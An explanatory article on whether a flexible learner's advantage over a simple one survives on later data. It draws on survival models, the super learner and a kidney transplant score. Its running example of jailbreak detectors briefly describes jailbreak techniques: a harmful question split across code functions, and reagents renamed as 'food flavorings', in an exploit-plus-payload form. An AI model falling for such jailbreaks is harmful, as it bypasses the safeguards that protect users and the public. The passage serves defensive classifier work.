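# Flexible and Simple Learners on Later Data: Evidence from Survival Models and AI Safety Classifiers

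## What is being compared, and what would it mean for an advantage to survive?

A prediction model estimates how likely an outcome is from facts about a case, such as a patient's age and tumour stage or the wording of a message. Its builders choose a method, called a learner, for deriving that estimate from past cases. A simple learner uses a restricted form, usually a weighted sum of the inputs. A flexible learner can fit many kinds of relationship between inputs and outcome, and it often predicts better on the data available when the builders choose. The model is then used on cases that arrive later, sometimes years later, and may differ from the old ones.

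Suppose a company wants to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that get its chatbot past its own safeguards. In January its engineers collect several thousand prompts, label each one as a jailbreak or as harmless, and build two detectors. For the first, they retrain an entire language model on the labeled prompts (called fine-tuning), which may change any of its weights. For the second, they leave the language model unchanged and fit a weighted sum of the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. The fine-tuned detector does better on January prompts that were kept out of training, so the company installs it. By October people have dropped some of the January tricks and invented others. The fine-tuned detector may still be ahead by the same margin, it may be ahead by less, or it may now do worse than the other detector.

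Medical statisticians face the same choice when they predict survival. Their usual simple learner is Cox regression, and one flexible learner is an ensemble method called the super learner.

### Cox regression

Cox regression is used to analyze the time until an event, such as death or relapse. *Survival Analysis Part II* (Bradburn, Clark and colleagues, 2003) describes it as the most common multivariate method for such data in medical research. Some patients have not had the event when a study ends. These patients are called censored, and researchers know only a lower limit on their time to the event.

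Cox (1972), in *Regression Models and Life-Tables*, proposed a model that in today's notation reads:

h(t|x) = h₀(t) exp(βx)

The left side is the hazard at time t for a patient with characteristics x, which is the rate at which the event occurs at that moment among patients who have not yet had it. The baseline hazard h₀(t) is the hazard of a patient whose x is zero, and it can vary freely over time. The factor exp(βx) scales it up or down. With several characteristics, βx stands for the sum β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …. If x is 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else, and β is 0.7, then exp(0.7) is about 2, so smokers have about twice the hazard at every moment. The survival probability is the baseline survival probability raised to the power exp(βx). If 90% of non-smokers live five years, the model's estimate for smokers is 0.9², or 81%.

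Cox found a way to estimate β without knowing the baseline hazard. For each death, his method takes everyone still under observation and computes the probability that, given that one of them died, it was the patient who did. This probability is that patient's exp(βx) divided by the sum of exp(βx) over the whole group. If smoking doubles the hazard, and one smoker and two non-smokers are at risk, the probability that the smoker is the one who died is 2/(2+1+1), or one half. The baseline hazard cancels because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator. The estimate of β is the value that maximizes the product of these probabilities over all the deaths.

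The Cox model assumes proportional hazards. The ratio between two patients' hazards has to stay the same throughout follow-up, so their hazard curves cannot cross, start together and then diverge, or converge on a common value. *Modeling survival in colon cancer* gives the last two patterns as examples of non-proportional hazards. An operation that is dangerous in its first month and protective for years afterwards violates the assumption, and a plain Cox model will give one compromise ratio for the whole period. The formula also restricts how x affects the hazard. Each extra year of age multiplies the hazard by the same factor at 40 as at 80, and smoking multiplies it by the same factor at every age.

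An analyst can relax all of these assumptions by hand. Cox showed how to add a term that multiplies x by t, so that the ratio can rise or fall during follow-up. The method is a simple learner because its fitting procedure does not search for such terms, so the analyst has to specify them.

In the formula, t is the time since diagnosis or the start of treatment, but whether an advantage survives is a question about calendar time. Even if hazards are perfectly proportional among patients diagnosed in 2010, a model fitted to those patients may give the wrong risks for patients diagnosed in 2020.

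### The super learner

Nobody can know in advance which method will suit a given dataset. Van der Laan, Polley and Hubbard (2007), in *Super Learner*, answered this by letting the data weight a whole set of methods. Keogh, Diaz-Ordaz and colleagues (2025), in *The super learner for time-to-event outcomes*, lay out the steps for survival data:

1. The analyst draws up a library of candidate models. It might hold a Cox model, a Cox model with a penalty on large coefficients, a parametric survival model and a random survival forest (an average over many decision trees).
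2. The analyst divides the patients into folds, say ten, fits every candidate on nine of them and predicts the patients in the tenth. After ten rounds each patient has a prediction from each candidate, always from a version that had not seen that patient.
3. A loss function scores the gap between these cross-validated predictions and what happened. A common choice is the squared error, with extra weights to make up for censoring.
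4. A regression of the outcomes on the predictions finds the mixture with the smallest loss. The weights may not be negative and they sum to 1.
5. The analyst refits every candidate with a non-zero weight on all the patients and combines their predictions using the weights from step 4.

Suppose the weights are 0.5 for the Cox model, 0.3 for the forest and 0.2 for the parametric model, and the three models predict survival probabilities of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 for a new patient. The super learner's prediction is 0.40 + 0.21 + 0.12, or 0.73. A simpler version, the discrete super learner, uses only the candidate with the lowest cross-validated loss.

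Cox regression can thus sit inside the super learner, and where it fits the data well it can take most of the weight. This gives the method its well-known guarantee: in large samples it does about as well as the best candidate in its library. Van der Laan and colleagues state it as an inequality. Call the expected loss of a model on a new case its risk, and call the distance from the lowest risk any prediction rule could reach its excess risk. Then, for any positive number λ,

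excess risk of the chosen candidate ≤ (1 + 2λ) × excess risk of the oracle + 2C(λ) × (1 + log K)/(np)

where both excess risks are averages over possible samples. The oracle is the candidate that someone who knew the true distribution of the data would pick. K is the number of candidates, n the number of cases, p the share of them in the validation fold, and C(λ) a constant that does not depend on the sample. The last term is the cost of having to choose by cross-validation, and a long library adds little to it. Going from 10 candidates to 100 raises 1 + log K from about 3.3 to 5.6, while going from 1,000 cases to 10,000 cuts the whole term to a tenth. To cover mixtures, van der Laan and colleagues treat a fine grid of weightings as the list of candidates. *Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) gives the guarantee in the same form, as a result about choosing among finitely many sets of weights,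 with a remainder that shrinks like log n/n.

The inequality compares the super learner with its own library, so a library of poor models yields a poor super learner. The theorem also assumes independent cases from one distribution, and that same distribution defines the risk on both sides of the inequality. For later data, this assumption matters more than the quality of the library. Phillips, van der Laan and colleagues (2022) write in *Practical considerations for specifying a super learner* that cross-validation estimates performance on "novel data drawn from the same distribution as the training data". *Super learning in the SAS system* (2018) includes the same condition in its description of the method's purpose.

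Phillips and colleagues also advise that including a weak candidate in the library does no harm, since the super learner can give it a weight of zero. That holds if the candidate predicts the development data (the data on which the analyst fits, tunes and chooses the model) badly. But a candidate that predicts January well and October badly scores very well in every fold and receives its full weight. The theorem applies to October only if October resembles January. Otherwise, the super learner may still do at least as well as Cox regression in October, but the proof no longer rules out its doing worse.

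### Jailbreaks and safety classifiers

A safety classifier is a model that labels prompts or responses as harmful, or as attempts to defeat an AI system's safeguards, known as jailbreaks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes some jailbreaks in its post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Some attackers hid a harmful question in functions scattered through a codebase and told the model to reassemble it. Others had the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings" so that its answer looked innocent on its own. Most jailbreaks of this sort combine a reusable part, called the exploit, with a harmful request that the attacker inserts into it, called the payload.

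Anthropic's current system contains both kinds of learner. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum over the internal activations of the model already answering the user, screens all traffic with almost no extra computation. Exchanges it flags go to an ensemble of the probe and a more powerful classifier that processes the prompt and response together. Anthropic kept both because, in testing, each caught some things the other missed.

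The probe is a simple learner, as is logistic regression on word counts or any other fixed set of features. A fully fine-tuned language model is a flexible learner, as is a boosted ensemble of decision trees or a super learner with such models in its library. The probe counts as simple, even though its features come from an enormous network, because the labelled examples can change relatively little. A probe on 4,000 activations fits 4,001 numbers, while full fine-tuning can change billions. The analogy with Cox regression rests on this restriction and does not extend to the outcome, because a prompt either is or is not a jailbreak, with no waiting time or censoring.

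Anthropic's first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, and further adversarial testing then found the two kinds of attack described above. The classifiers may have been vulnerable to both from the first day, so finding the attacks later does not show that performance declined over time.

### Scoring a prediction

Whether a flexible learner has an advantage depends on the score used to compare it with a simple one. Five invented prompts are enough to illustrate most of the common scores. Two are jailbreaks, and a detector gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 of being jailbreaks. The other three are harmless and get 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1.

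If the detector blocks every prompt that scores above 0.5, it catches one of the two jailbreaks, a true positive rate of 50%, and blocks one of the three harmless prompts, a false positive rate of 33%. On real traffic, the false positive rate has to be very low because most prompts are harmless. If a million prompts include a thousand jailbreaks, a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% raises 950 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones.

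The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not use a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. The detector orders five of the six possible pairs here correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The AUROC measures only discrimination, which is how well the detector ranks cases. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) notes that dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged.

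With survival data, the AUROC has to be calculated for a particular time, because a patient without the event today may have it next year. *Time-dependent ROC curve analysis in medical research* (Kamarudin, Cox and Kolamunnage-Dona, 2017) identifies as most relevant to clinical work a definition in which the cases at time t are the patients who have had the event by then and the controls are those still free of it. Suppose a model gives patients A, B and C risks of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and A dies in year 1, B dies in year 4 and C is alive in year 6. At two years, A is the only case and ranks above both controls, so the AUROC is 1. At five years, B is also a case, and the AUROC is 0.5 because A ranks above C but B ranks below C. If a patient left the study alive in year 3, their status at year 5 is unknown, and dropping such patients can bias the result.

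The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 or 0. Lower is better. The five prompts contribute 0.01, 0.36, 0.36, 0.04 and 0.01, for an average of 0.16. A detector that gave every prompt a probability of 0.4, the overall frequency, would score 0.24. This baseline changes with the frequency. It is 0.25 when half the cases have the outcome and 0.09 when a tenth do. A Brier score can therefore improve between January and October only because jailbreaks became rarer. For the same reason, two learners' scores are comparable only on the same test cases.

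Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The calibration slope is the coefficient from a logistic regression of the outcomes on the log-odds of the predicted probabilities. Its target is 1, and a slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. For example, with a slope of 0.5 and no overall bias, 75% of the prompts given a 90% probability of being jailbreaks are jailbreaks, as are 25% of those given a 10% probability.

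Van Calster and colleagues give an example in which the test patients were recruited later than the development patients. The ADNEX model estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers used data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and the test set included 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019. At a 10% threshold, the model flagged 414 of 434 malignant tumours (95%) and 164 of 460 benign ones (36%). The AUROC (0.91) and calibration slope (0.93) were both good, but there were 23% more cancers than the sum of the predicted probabilities. The slope can be close to 1 despite this error because it reflects the spread of the predictions and not their overall level.

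Which model is ahead can even depend on the score used. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a test of two models of cardiovascular risk on two million British patients. NICE Framingham had the higher AUROC, 0.776 against 0.771 for QRISK2-2011, but it was worse for patients because it overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men for treatment, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2.

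### The advantage at three points

Once the score is fixed, the advantage is the flexible learner's score minus the simple learner's on the same test cases, with the sign turned round for measures such as the Brier score so that positive always favours the flexible learner. It can take quite different values depending on where one measures it. These invented AUROCs continue the example of the two detectors:

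| Test cases | Fine-tuned model | Linear probe | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| January prompts used for training | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| January prompts held out | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| October prompts | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.01 |

The top two rows cover the same period, so none of the drop between them is due to the passage of time. The fine-tuned model's score falls by 0.04 and the probe's by 0.01 because each had partly memorised its training prompts, the fine-tuned model more so. This drop is called optimism, the gap between a model's score on its own training data and its score on unseen data from the same period.

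Only the fall from the middle row to the bottom one is a loss over time. The fine-tuned model loses 0.07 and the probe loses 0.04, so the advantage shrinks by 0.03. The retained advantage is the later advantage divided by the held-out one, which is 0.01/0.04, or 25%. Comparing October directly with the training scores would show the advantage shrinking from 0.07 to 0.01, a drop of 0.06, and so would double the apparent loss over time.

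The same arithmetic shows that the advantage can hold steady or grow even when both detectors get worse. If the probe had also lost 0.07, both would be clearly worse in October, but the advantage would be unchanged. If the probe had lost 0.10, the advantage would have grown to 0.07 with no change in the fine-tuned model's loss. A report that a flexible model got worse on later data therefore doesn't show whether its advantage survived. That requires running the simple model on the same cases. The ratio can also mislead when the held-out advantage is small. If the held-out advantage is only 0.002, a later advantage of 0.004 counts as 200% retained but is probably noise, so the plain difference should be reported alongside the ratio.

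Drift, which separates the two lower rows, is a change over time in the inputs, in how common the outcome is, or in the relation between them. Its symptoms overlap with those of optimism. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) trace poor calibration to two sets of causes. The first is differences between populations, which vary from place to place and change as referral and treatment policies do. The second is problems in the modelling, chiefly overfitting, where a method too complex for the amount of data picks up random noise. Overfitting alone weakens discrimination and makes predicted risks too extreme in new patients, and a changed population can do both as well. One of their examples is a model of coronary artery disease, developed at 18 European and American centres, that had a calibration slope of 0.63 when other researchers tested it in Innsbruck. We can't tell from the slope alone how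 much of the miscalibration was due to problems already present when the model was developed.

The average prediction is a better clue. It will match the event rate almost automatically on held-out patients from the development population, so a large mismatch later, like the 23% excess of cancers in the ADNEX test, is hard to attribute to overfitting. The mismatch may still come from a change of hospitals rather than the passage of time. The ranking of cases has no similar check, so the middle row of the table is needed there.

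That row is also easy to bias. Van Calster and colleagues insist that internal validation means an independent evaluation of a model already chosen. If the engineers tried forty settings of the fine-tuned model and kept whichever scored best on the held-out January prompts, those prompts became development data, and part of the 0.04 is optimism from that selection. That part will disappear on the October prompts, and the drop will look like a loss over time.

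## Why might a flexible learner lose more over time, and why might it lose less?

How the company's two detectors will compare in October depends on what changes after January, and on whether the patterns behind the fine-tuned model's extra accuracy are still there. The company cannot learn this from a January held-out score, even an unbiased one.

### Three kinds of drift

In symbols, with x for the inputs of a case and y for its outcome, drift can change three things:

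- **p(x)**, how often each kind of input occurs. If p(y|x) stays the same, this is covariate shift. For example, more prompts arrive in Spanish, but any given prompt is as likely to be a jailbreak as before.
- **p(y)**, how common the outcome is. If p(x|y), the mix of inputs within each class, stays the same, this is prior probability shift. Jailbreaks might rise from 1% to 10% of traffic while looking just as they did.
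- **p(y|x)**, the probability of the outcome for a given input. This is concept shift. A phrase that only attackers used becomes a popular joke, and most prompts containing it are now harmless.

*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) sets out these definitions and notes that they overlap, because a change in p(y) can also change p(y|x). Suppose a phrase is 20 times as common in jailbreaks as in harmless prompts. By Bayes' theorem, if jailbreaks rise from 1% to 10% of traffic, the share of prompts containing the phrase that are jailbreaks rises from 17% to 69%. This kind of change is easy to correct, as *Shift Happens* (2021) explains, whereas other changes in p(y|x) are hard to adapt to because their form is unknown. The odds of being a jailbreak rise by the same factor, 11, for every prompt, so the ranking of prompts stays the same. A pure prior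 shift therefore doesn't change either detector's AUROC or the advantage measured by it.

It can be hard to tell which kind of drift has occurred. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives rising wages as an example of covariate shift that slowly spoils a credit rule based on income. But this is covariate shift only if a given income still implies the same risk of default. If prices have risen too, the same salary buys less and implies a different risk, so p(y|x) has also changed.

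### Hand's case for simple learners

The best-known argument that flexible learners lose more comes from the statistician David Hand's *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), which begins with how little they gain over simple ones. For ten randomly selected datasets, Hand compared the error rate of linear discriminant analysis, a weighted-sum method from 1936, with the lowest he could find for any method. The linear method achieved 85% to 100% of the best method's improvement over always guessing the most common class. On the Segmentation dataset, guessing was wrong 76% of the time, the linear method 8.3% and the best method 1.4%, so the linear method achieved 91% of the improvement.

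One reason is that inputs tend to carry overlapping information. Suppose every input has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and with every other input. By Hand's formula, the first input explains 25% of the variance in the outcome, the second adds 8% and the third adds 4%. Such diminishing returns are common but not universal. Stine (2006), in *Comment*, constructed four inputs, each equally correlated with the outcome, that explain a cumulative 3%, 11%, 24% and 100% of the variance as an analyst adds them one by one. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, compared one-level and two-level decision trees on 15 real datasets and found diminishing returns on many of them, but on four of the 15 the second level added more accuracy than the first.

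Hand then argued that the small late gains are also the least likely to last. They come from fitting fine details of the development population, and Hand expected "the grosser features of the distributions" to be more likely to persist. Unlike the random noise that an overfitted model picks up, these details are real when the model is developed, so fitting them improves the held-out score, but they disappear as the population changes.

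Hand used a large British bank's records of 92,258 customers who took out two-year personal loans between 1993 and 1997. He fitted a linear rule and a decision tree to every second customer among the first 5,000. He tested both on the other customers in that group, and then on every second customer up to the 60,000th. The tree did better at first, but its lead had begun to shrink by around the 40,000th customer. The bank could have started using either model at about then, because it had to wait two years to learn who repaid.

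This is close to the comparison that the company with the two detectors needs, but it involves only one bank and one decision tree, and a single tree is a poor substitute for a forest or a super learner. The tree's lead over the linear rule shrank but did not reverse. In *Comment*, Gayler (2006), a credit-scoring practitioner, thought that the tree might eventually do worse. Gayler reported that the oldest data behind a credit model are commonly three years old when a lender starts using it, and that lenders often use it for three more years. Practitioners therefore prefer main effects, where an input has the same effect whatever the other inputs are, to interactions, where its effect depends on the other inputs. They tend to believe that main effects are more stable, though Gayler gave no measurements to support this.

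### The replies to Hand

Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, disagreed that simple methods resist drift better. Most modern methods have a setting, called regularization, that controls how closely they fit the development data. At the strongest setting, the model makes the same prediction for everyone. Friedman saw no reason to expect a linear method to hold up better than a heavily regularized flexible one when no one knows what will drift. The trouble arises when analysts choose the setting by cross-validation, which picks the amount of regularization that works best if the future resembles the past. That amount is too little if the population changes.

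Hand agreed in his *Rejoinder* (2006) that analysts who expect drift should regularize more. But he saw no reason to expect the regularized flexible model to beat the simple one if they can't tell how much more to regularize. He also suggested that he and Friedman had different problems in mind. Friedman had cited science and engineering, where the underlying laws tend to be stable, while Hand worked on credit scoring and fraud detection. Jailbreak detection is more like fraud detection, because attackers can change their behavior in response to the detector.

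Friedman and Hand also disagreed about how to read the error rates. Friedman pointed out that the linear method makes nearly six times as many errors as the best method on the Segmentation data, and that a post office pays twice as much to handle misdirected mail if its zip code reader makes twice as many errors. Hand accepted this for stable problems like reading zip codes. But where populations change quickly, he would put little trust even in a tenfold reduction in errors if it was only from 0.1% to 0.01%, because a slight change in the population could outweigh it.

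Both doubted that published comparisons can establish small advantages. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, describes a recent case from network intrusion detection. In one study, a random forest did best, with 99.9% accuracy against 98% for neural networks. In each of two others, a different kind of neural network did best. Le attributes the conflict to differences in study design. An advantage of that size may never have existed, in which case its disappearance on later data would not be evidence of drift.

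Stine wanted to see more real cases of complex models failing, and described helping a company build a model to predict which job applicants would succeed. It took two years to learn who had succeeded, and by then the economy and the applicants had changed. The company had also rearranged its application form to emphasize the questions that the model relied on. The model did poorly, but Stine doubted that any model would have done well, so this is not quite the kind of case Stine wanted.

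### Shortcut features

A model may also rely on a feature that correlates with the outcome in the development data for no lasting reason. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* describes a model that learns to recognize cows by the grass behind them. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists similar shortcuts in other data, including rare words in text and clinical rules of thumb in medical records. A jailbreak detector might learn the formatting habits of the forum that supplied most of its January examples.

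Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, tested networks on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background usually matches the type of bird. A network trained in the ordinary way had high average accuracy but got only 57.3% right in its worst group. Rebalancing the training data raised that to 80.8%, so a large part of the failure came from the data rather than the network's flexibility.

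A flexible learner can find more shortcuts than a simple one. For example, full fine-tuning can build a detector for a rare phrase, while a linear probe could use that phrase only if the frozen model already represented it. But Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that shortcuts are often the simplest patterns in the data. A simple learner such as a weighted sum can rely on them too, so we can't tell from the existence of shortcuts alone which learner will lose more.

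### How a simple learner can lose more

A flexible learner might lose less over time because it is more likely to have the right form. Hand conceded that a change in p(x), the mix of inputs, will not by itself harm a model that has the right form and includes every input that matters. A simple learner with the wrong form is only the best compromise for the mix of inputs in the development data, and it stops being the best when that mix changes.

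Suppose that y = x² exactly, without noise, and that the development inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The straight line with the smallest mean squared error is x − 1/6, with an error of 1/180, or 0.0056. An ensemble of decision trees with plenty of data follows the curve almost perfectly. The table gives their errors on four sets of test cases:

| Test cases | Line | Tree ensemble | Advantage |
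|---|---|---|---|
| x from 0 to 1, as in development | 0.0056 | about 0 | 0.0056 |
| x from 0 to 0.1 | 0.015 | about 0 | 0.015 |
| x from 1 to 2 | 1.34 | 2.53 | −1.19 |
| x from 0 to 1, but now y = x | 0.028 | 0.033 | −0.0056 |

In the second row, all the inputs are in a range the development data covered, and the line's error nearly triples. The line has a slope of 1, while the best line for the new inputs would have a slope of 0.1. The trees still fit, so their advantage grows to 2.7 times its original size.

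In the third row, the inputs are outside the old range. A decision tree predicts the average outcome of the development cases in the same branch, so it predicts about 1 for any x above 1, even when the true value is 4. The line is also badly wrong, but it continues to rise. The relation between x and y is the same in both rows, so knowing that the drift is only covariate shift is not enough to predict which learner will do better.

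The fourth row is a concept shift of the kind Hand feared. The upward trend remains but the curve disappears, so the trees reproduce a detail that no longer exists. In this example, if the later relation is a straight line plus c times x², and the inputs are still spread evenly from 0 to 1, the trees' advantage is exactly (2c − 1)/180. Changes in the straight-line part don't affect it because they add equally to both errors. The advantage shrinks as soon as the curve begins to flatten, but the trees stay ahead until half of the curve is gone.

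Gayler suggested fitting a linear rule first and then fitting a tree to its errors. In this example, the combined model has an error near 0 in the first two rows. For x from 1 to 2, it predicts about x and has an error of 1.03, which is lower than either model's error alone.

### Accuracy on the line

In the largest early test, models that did better on held-out data from the original source often also did better on data from a shifted one. We would expect the opposite if Hand's account usually held. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, mostly on image tasks, and tested each on both kinds of data. The models included logistic regression, nearest neighbors and random forests as well as deep networks. On many of the shifts, all of the models fell close to a single rising line when accuracy on the shifted data was plotted against accuracy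 on the held-out data.

One of these shifts was partly a shift in time. The models learned to classify satellite images from 2002 to 2013. The shifted test measured each model's accuracy on images from 2016 to 2018, in the region where it did worst. Across 162 models, accuracy on the old images explained 98% of the variation in accuracy on the new ones.

The line is straight only after a transformation called the probit, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. In a simplified model that Miller and colleagues used to explain the pattern, the shift multiplies every classifier's probit-transformed accuracy by about the same number. If that number is 0.7, two detectors with held-out accuracies of 95% and 91% would later have accuracies of about 87.5% and 82.6%. Both would be worse, but the first detector's advantage would grow from 4 points to about 4.9.

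These findings may not carry over to patients or borrowers. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) observes that shifts in image data are mostly changes in p(x), because people label a picture of a cow the same way wherever it was taken. In tables of records, p(y|x) often changes because the tables leave out variables that matter.

### Exceptions to the line

Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions to the line. In Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting cancer, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on a new one. They cited concurrent work showing that pretrained models start above the line and move back towards it during fine-tuning, gaining accuracy but losing some of their extra robustness. They also showed that the line can disappear if an adversary who knows the models chooses the shift.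 If jailbreak attackers spend the year working around the fine-tuned detector, many of October's prompts will exploit its particular weaknesses. The detector could then lose more than the probe because it was the one installed, rather than because it was flexible.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where accuracy on new data falls as accuracy on familiar data rises. On Camelyon17, longer training tended to raise accuracy on the familiar hospitals and lower it on the new one. They saw a similar trade-off on a time-ordered set of research papers, where the training stage that was best on old papers was not the best on later ones. They argue that earlier studies missed this pattern because they compared only fully trained models or chose models by their held-out scores. Their Camelyon17 models were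 linear classifiers on frozen features, the same design as the company's probe, so simple learners can also show this trade-off.

Sanyal and colleagues found a condition under which a flexible learner might lose more. They trained over 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a shortcut to the label, and corrupted each label with probability 0.5. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, higher held-out accuracy went with lower accuracy on the shifted images. The relation was positive when the labels were clean, and positive but weaker when the networks did not fit all the noise. A fully fine-tuned model can memorize wrong labels far more easily than a small probe can. But a corruption rate of one half is very high, and in a second experiment, on handwritten digits, low rates did not reverse the relation.

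Even when models with better held-out accuracy do better on shifted data overall, they can do worse on some of the cases. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched shifted test sets for subsets where models with better held-out accuracy did worse. They found one containing about half of a set of online comments labeled as toxic or not, and another containing about 75% of a set of chest X-rays. The search was designed to find such subsets, so their size does not show how often a flexible learner would fall behind in practice. But randomly chosen subsets kept the positive relation, and the researchers checked the selected subsets on models not used in the search. The comments differed in the demographic groups they mentioned, not in their dates.

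Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly, in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, that most popular benchmarks show the line because their shortcuts never become harmful. On this view, the line reflects the shifts researchers chose to test as much as it reflects the models.

### What each account predicts

These accounts can all be right about different data. A smaller average advantage on later cases fits several of them, so it helps to know what else each one leads us to expect:

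| Account | Advantage on later data | Further sign |
|---|---|---|
| Fine details fade (Hand) | Shrinks as the models age, and may reverse | More regularization lowers the flexible learner's held-out score but raises its later score |
| The simple learner has the wrong form | Holds or grows while inputs stay within the old range | Refitting the simple learner on recent cases recovers much of its loss |
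| The flexible learner extrapolates badly | Reverses on cases unlike any in the development data | The advantage survives on familiar cases |
| Accuracy on the line (Miller and colleagues) | Stays positive although both learners get worse | Other models keep their order too |
| The flexible learner memorized wrong labels (Sanyal and colleagues) | Shrinks or reverses where shortcuts fail | Cleaning the labels or stopping training earlier helps |
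| Only p(y) changed | Unchanged in AUROC, though it may change in Brier score | Correcting for the new frequency restores calibration |

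## What happened when flexible survival models and Cox regression were tested on later patients?

Doctors in several French hospitals use a Cox-based formula called the Kidney Transplant Failure Score (KTFS) to estimate whether a transplanted kidney will fail. In *What if we had built a prediction model*, Chatton, Pilote and colleagues (2024) trained a super learner on the patient records used to develop the KTFS, then compared the two models on patients treated about ten years later. The company with two jailbreak detectors would want to run this kind of comparison, but survival researchers have published few others like it.

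### The Kidney Transplant Failure Score

Doctors calculate the KTFS one year after a transplant to estimate the probability that the patient will return to dialysis within the next seven years. The inputs are the patient's sex, age and number of previous transplants, the donor's last creatinine level, the patient's creatinine level at three and twelve months, the protein in the patient's urine at twelve months, and whether the patient had an acute rejection in the first year. Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood.

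Six weeks before the super learner study, the same team published a separate test of the score. In it, Chatton, Assob Feugo and colleagues, in *A Canado-European external validation of the Kidney Transplant Failure Score*, give the formula as

probability of failure = 1 − 0.996233^exp(PI)

where PI, the prognostic index, is a weighted sum of the inputs. Their example is a 45-year-old man with his second transplant, no rejection, creatinine of 142 and then 140 µmol/L, and 1.2 grams of urinary protein a day. His index is 3.94, so his probability of failure is 18%. An acute rejection would have added 0.25 to the index and raised the probability to 22%.

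The KTFS is more elaborate than a plain Cox model because its developers put in by hand some of the curves and interactions that a flexible learner would search for. They used the square root of twelve-month creatinine and the square of urinary protein, and they let the effect of urinary protein differ between men and women.

After fitting the coefficients with Cox regression, they also adjusted them, using an optimization routine to maximize the AUROC at seven years on the development data. Most coefficients changed only a little, although two small ones changed sign. Doctors use the adjusted set. Because the AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, this adjustment did nothing to keep the predicted probabilities at the right level.

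### The test ten years later

The development data came from DIVAT, a French cohort of 2,169 transplant patients, 182 of whom lost the transplanted kidney. For the later data, Chatton and colleagues took 2,329 patients in the same geographical population from EKiTE, a European network of transplant centers.

Transplantation had changed in the meantime. The companion study describes 2,326 French patients who received a kidney at EKiTE's centers between 2010 and 2015, almost certainly nearly the same group. Their donors were 55 years old on average, compared with 45 in the development data. The kidneys had spent 18 hours in cold storage instead of 24, and 9% of patients had an acute rejection in the first year, down from 24%. The share who died during follow-up rose from 3.6% to 10.9%, partly because the follow-up was longer. The KTFS treats patients who die as censored.

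Chatton and colleagues estimated both models' performance in DIVAT by internal validation, so the DIVAT figures belong in the held-out row of the earlier table. The super learner had an AUROC of 0.83 (95% interval 0.79 to 0.87) and the KTFS had 0.76 (0.70 to 0.82). In EKiTE, the super learner's AUROC fell to 0.80 (0.76 to 0.83), while that of the KTFS "remained stable". The team concluded that the two models ranked the later patients about equally well.

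### How much of the advantage survived

The retained advantage depends on which number "stable" refers to. For the French patients in the companion study, Chatton and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.80 (0.77 to 0.84) with the original Cox coefficients and 0.82 (0.78 to 0.85) with the adjusted ones. The table shows the retained advantage that each value would imply, and what it would be if the score had stayed at exactly 0.76.

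| KTFS on later patients | AUROC | Super learner's later advantage | Retained advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged from DIVAT | 0.76 | 0.04 | 57% |
| Original Cox coefficients | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Adjusted coefficients | 0.82 | −0.02 | −29% |

The last row is probably the right one. The super learner study found that the KTFS underestimated how many transplants would survive in the later cohort. In the companion study, the adjusted coefficients also underestimated survival among French patients, while the original ones overestimated it. Still, a gap of 0.02 is far too small to show that the super learner had fallen behind. Both lower rows suggest that its lead had shrunk to around zero.

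Dividing the width of each published 95% interval by 3.92 gives standard errors of roughly 0.020 for the super learner and 0.031 for the KTFS in DIVAT, and 0.018 for each in EKiTE. If the two models' errors were independent, the advantage would be 0.07 ± 0.07 in DIVAT and, using the middle row, 0.00 ± 0.05 in EKiTE. The loss of advantage would be 0.07 ± 0.09, which is compatible with no loss.

But the errors are not independent, because both models ranked the same patients. A sample with unusually predictable patients raises both models' scores. If the correlation between the errors is 0.5, the margins narrow to 0.05 and 0.035, and the loss becomes 0.07 ± 0.06. The evidence that the advantage shrank is therefore borderline, and it depends on a correlation that would have to be estimated from the patients' records. The retained advantage is even less certain. If the 0.07 is treated as exact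 and the correlation is still assumed to be 0.5, it could range from about −50% to 50%.

With the original coefficients, the super learner lost 0.03 on later patients and the Cox-based KTFS gained 0.04, so more than half of the super learner's lost advantage came from the KTFS improving. With the adjusted coefficients, the KTFS gained 0.06, which accounts for two-thirds of the lost advantage. Hand's argument that fine details fade can explain why a flexible model would get worse, but not why a simple one would improve.

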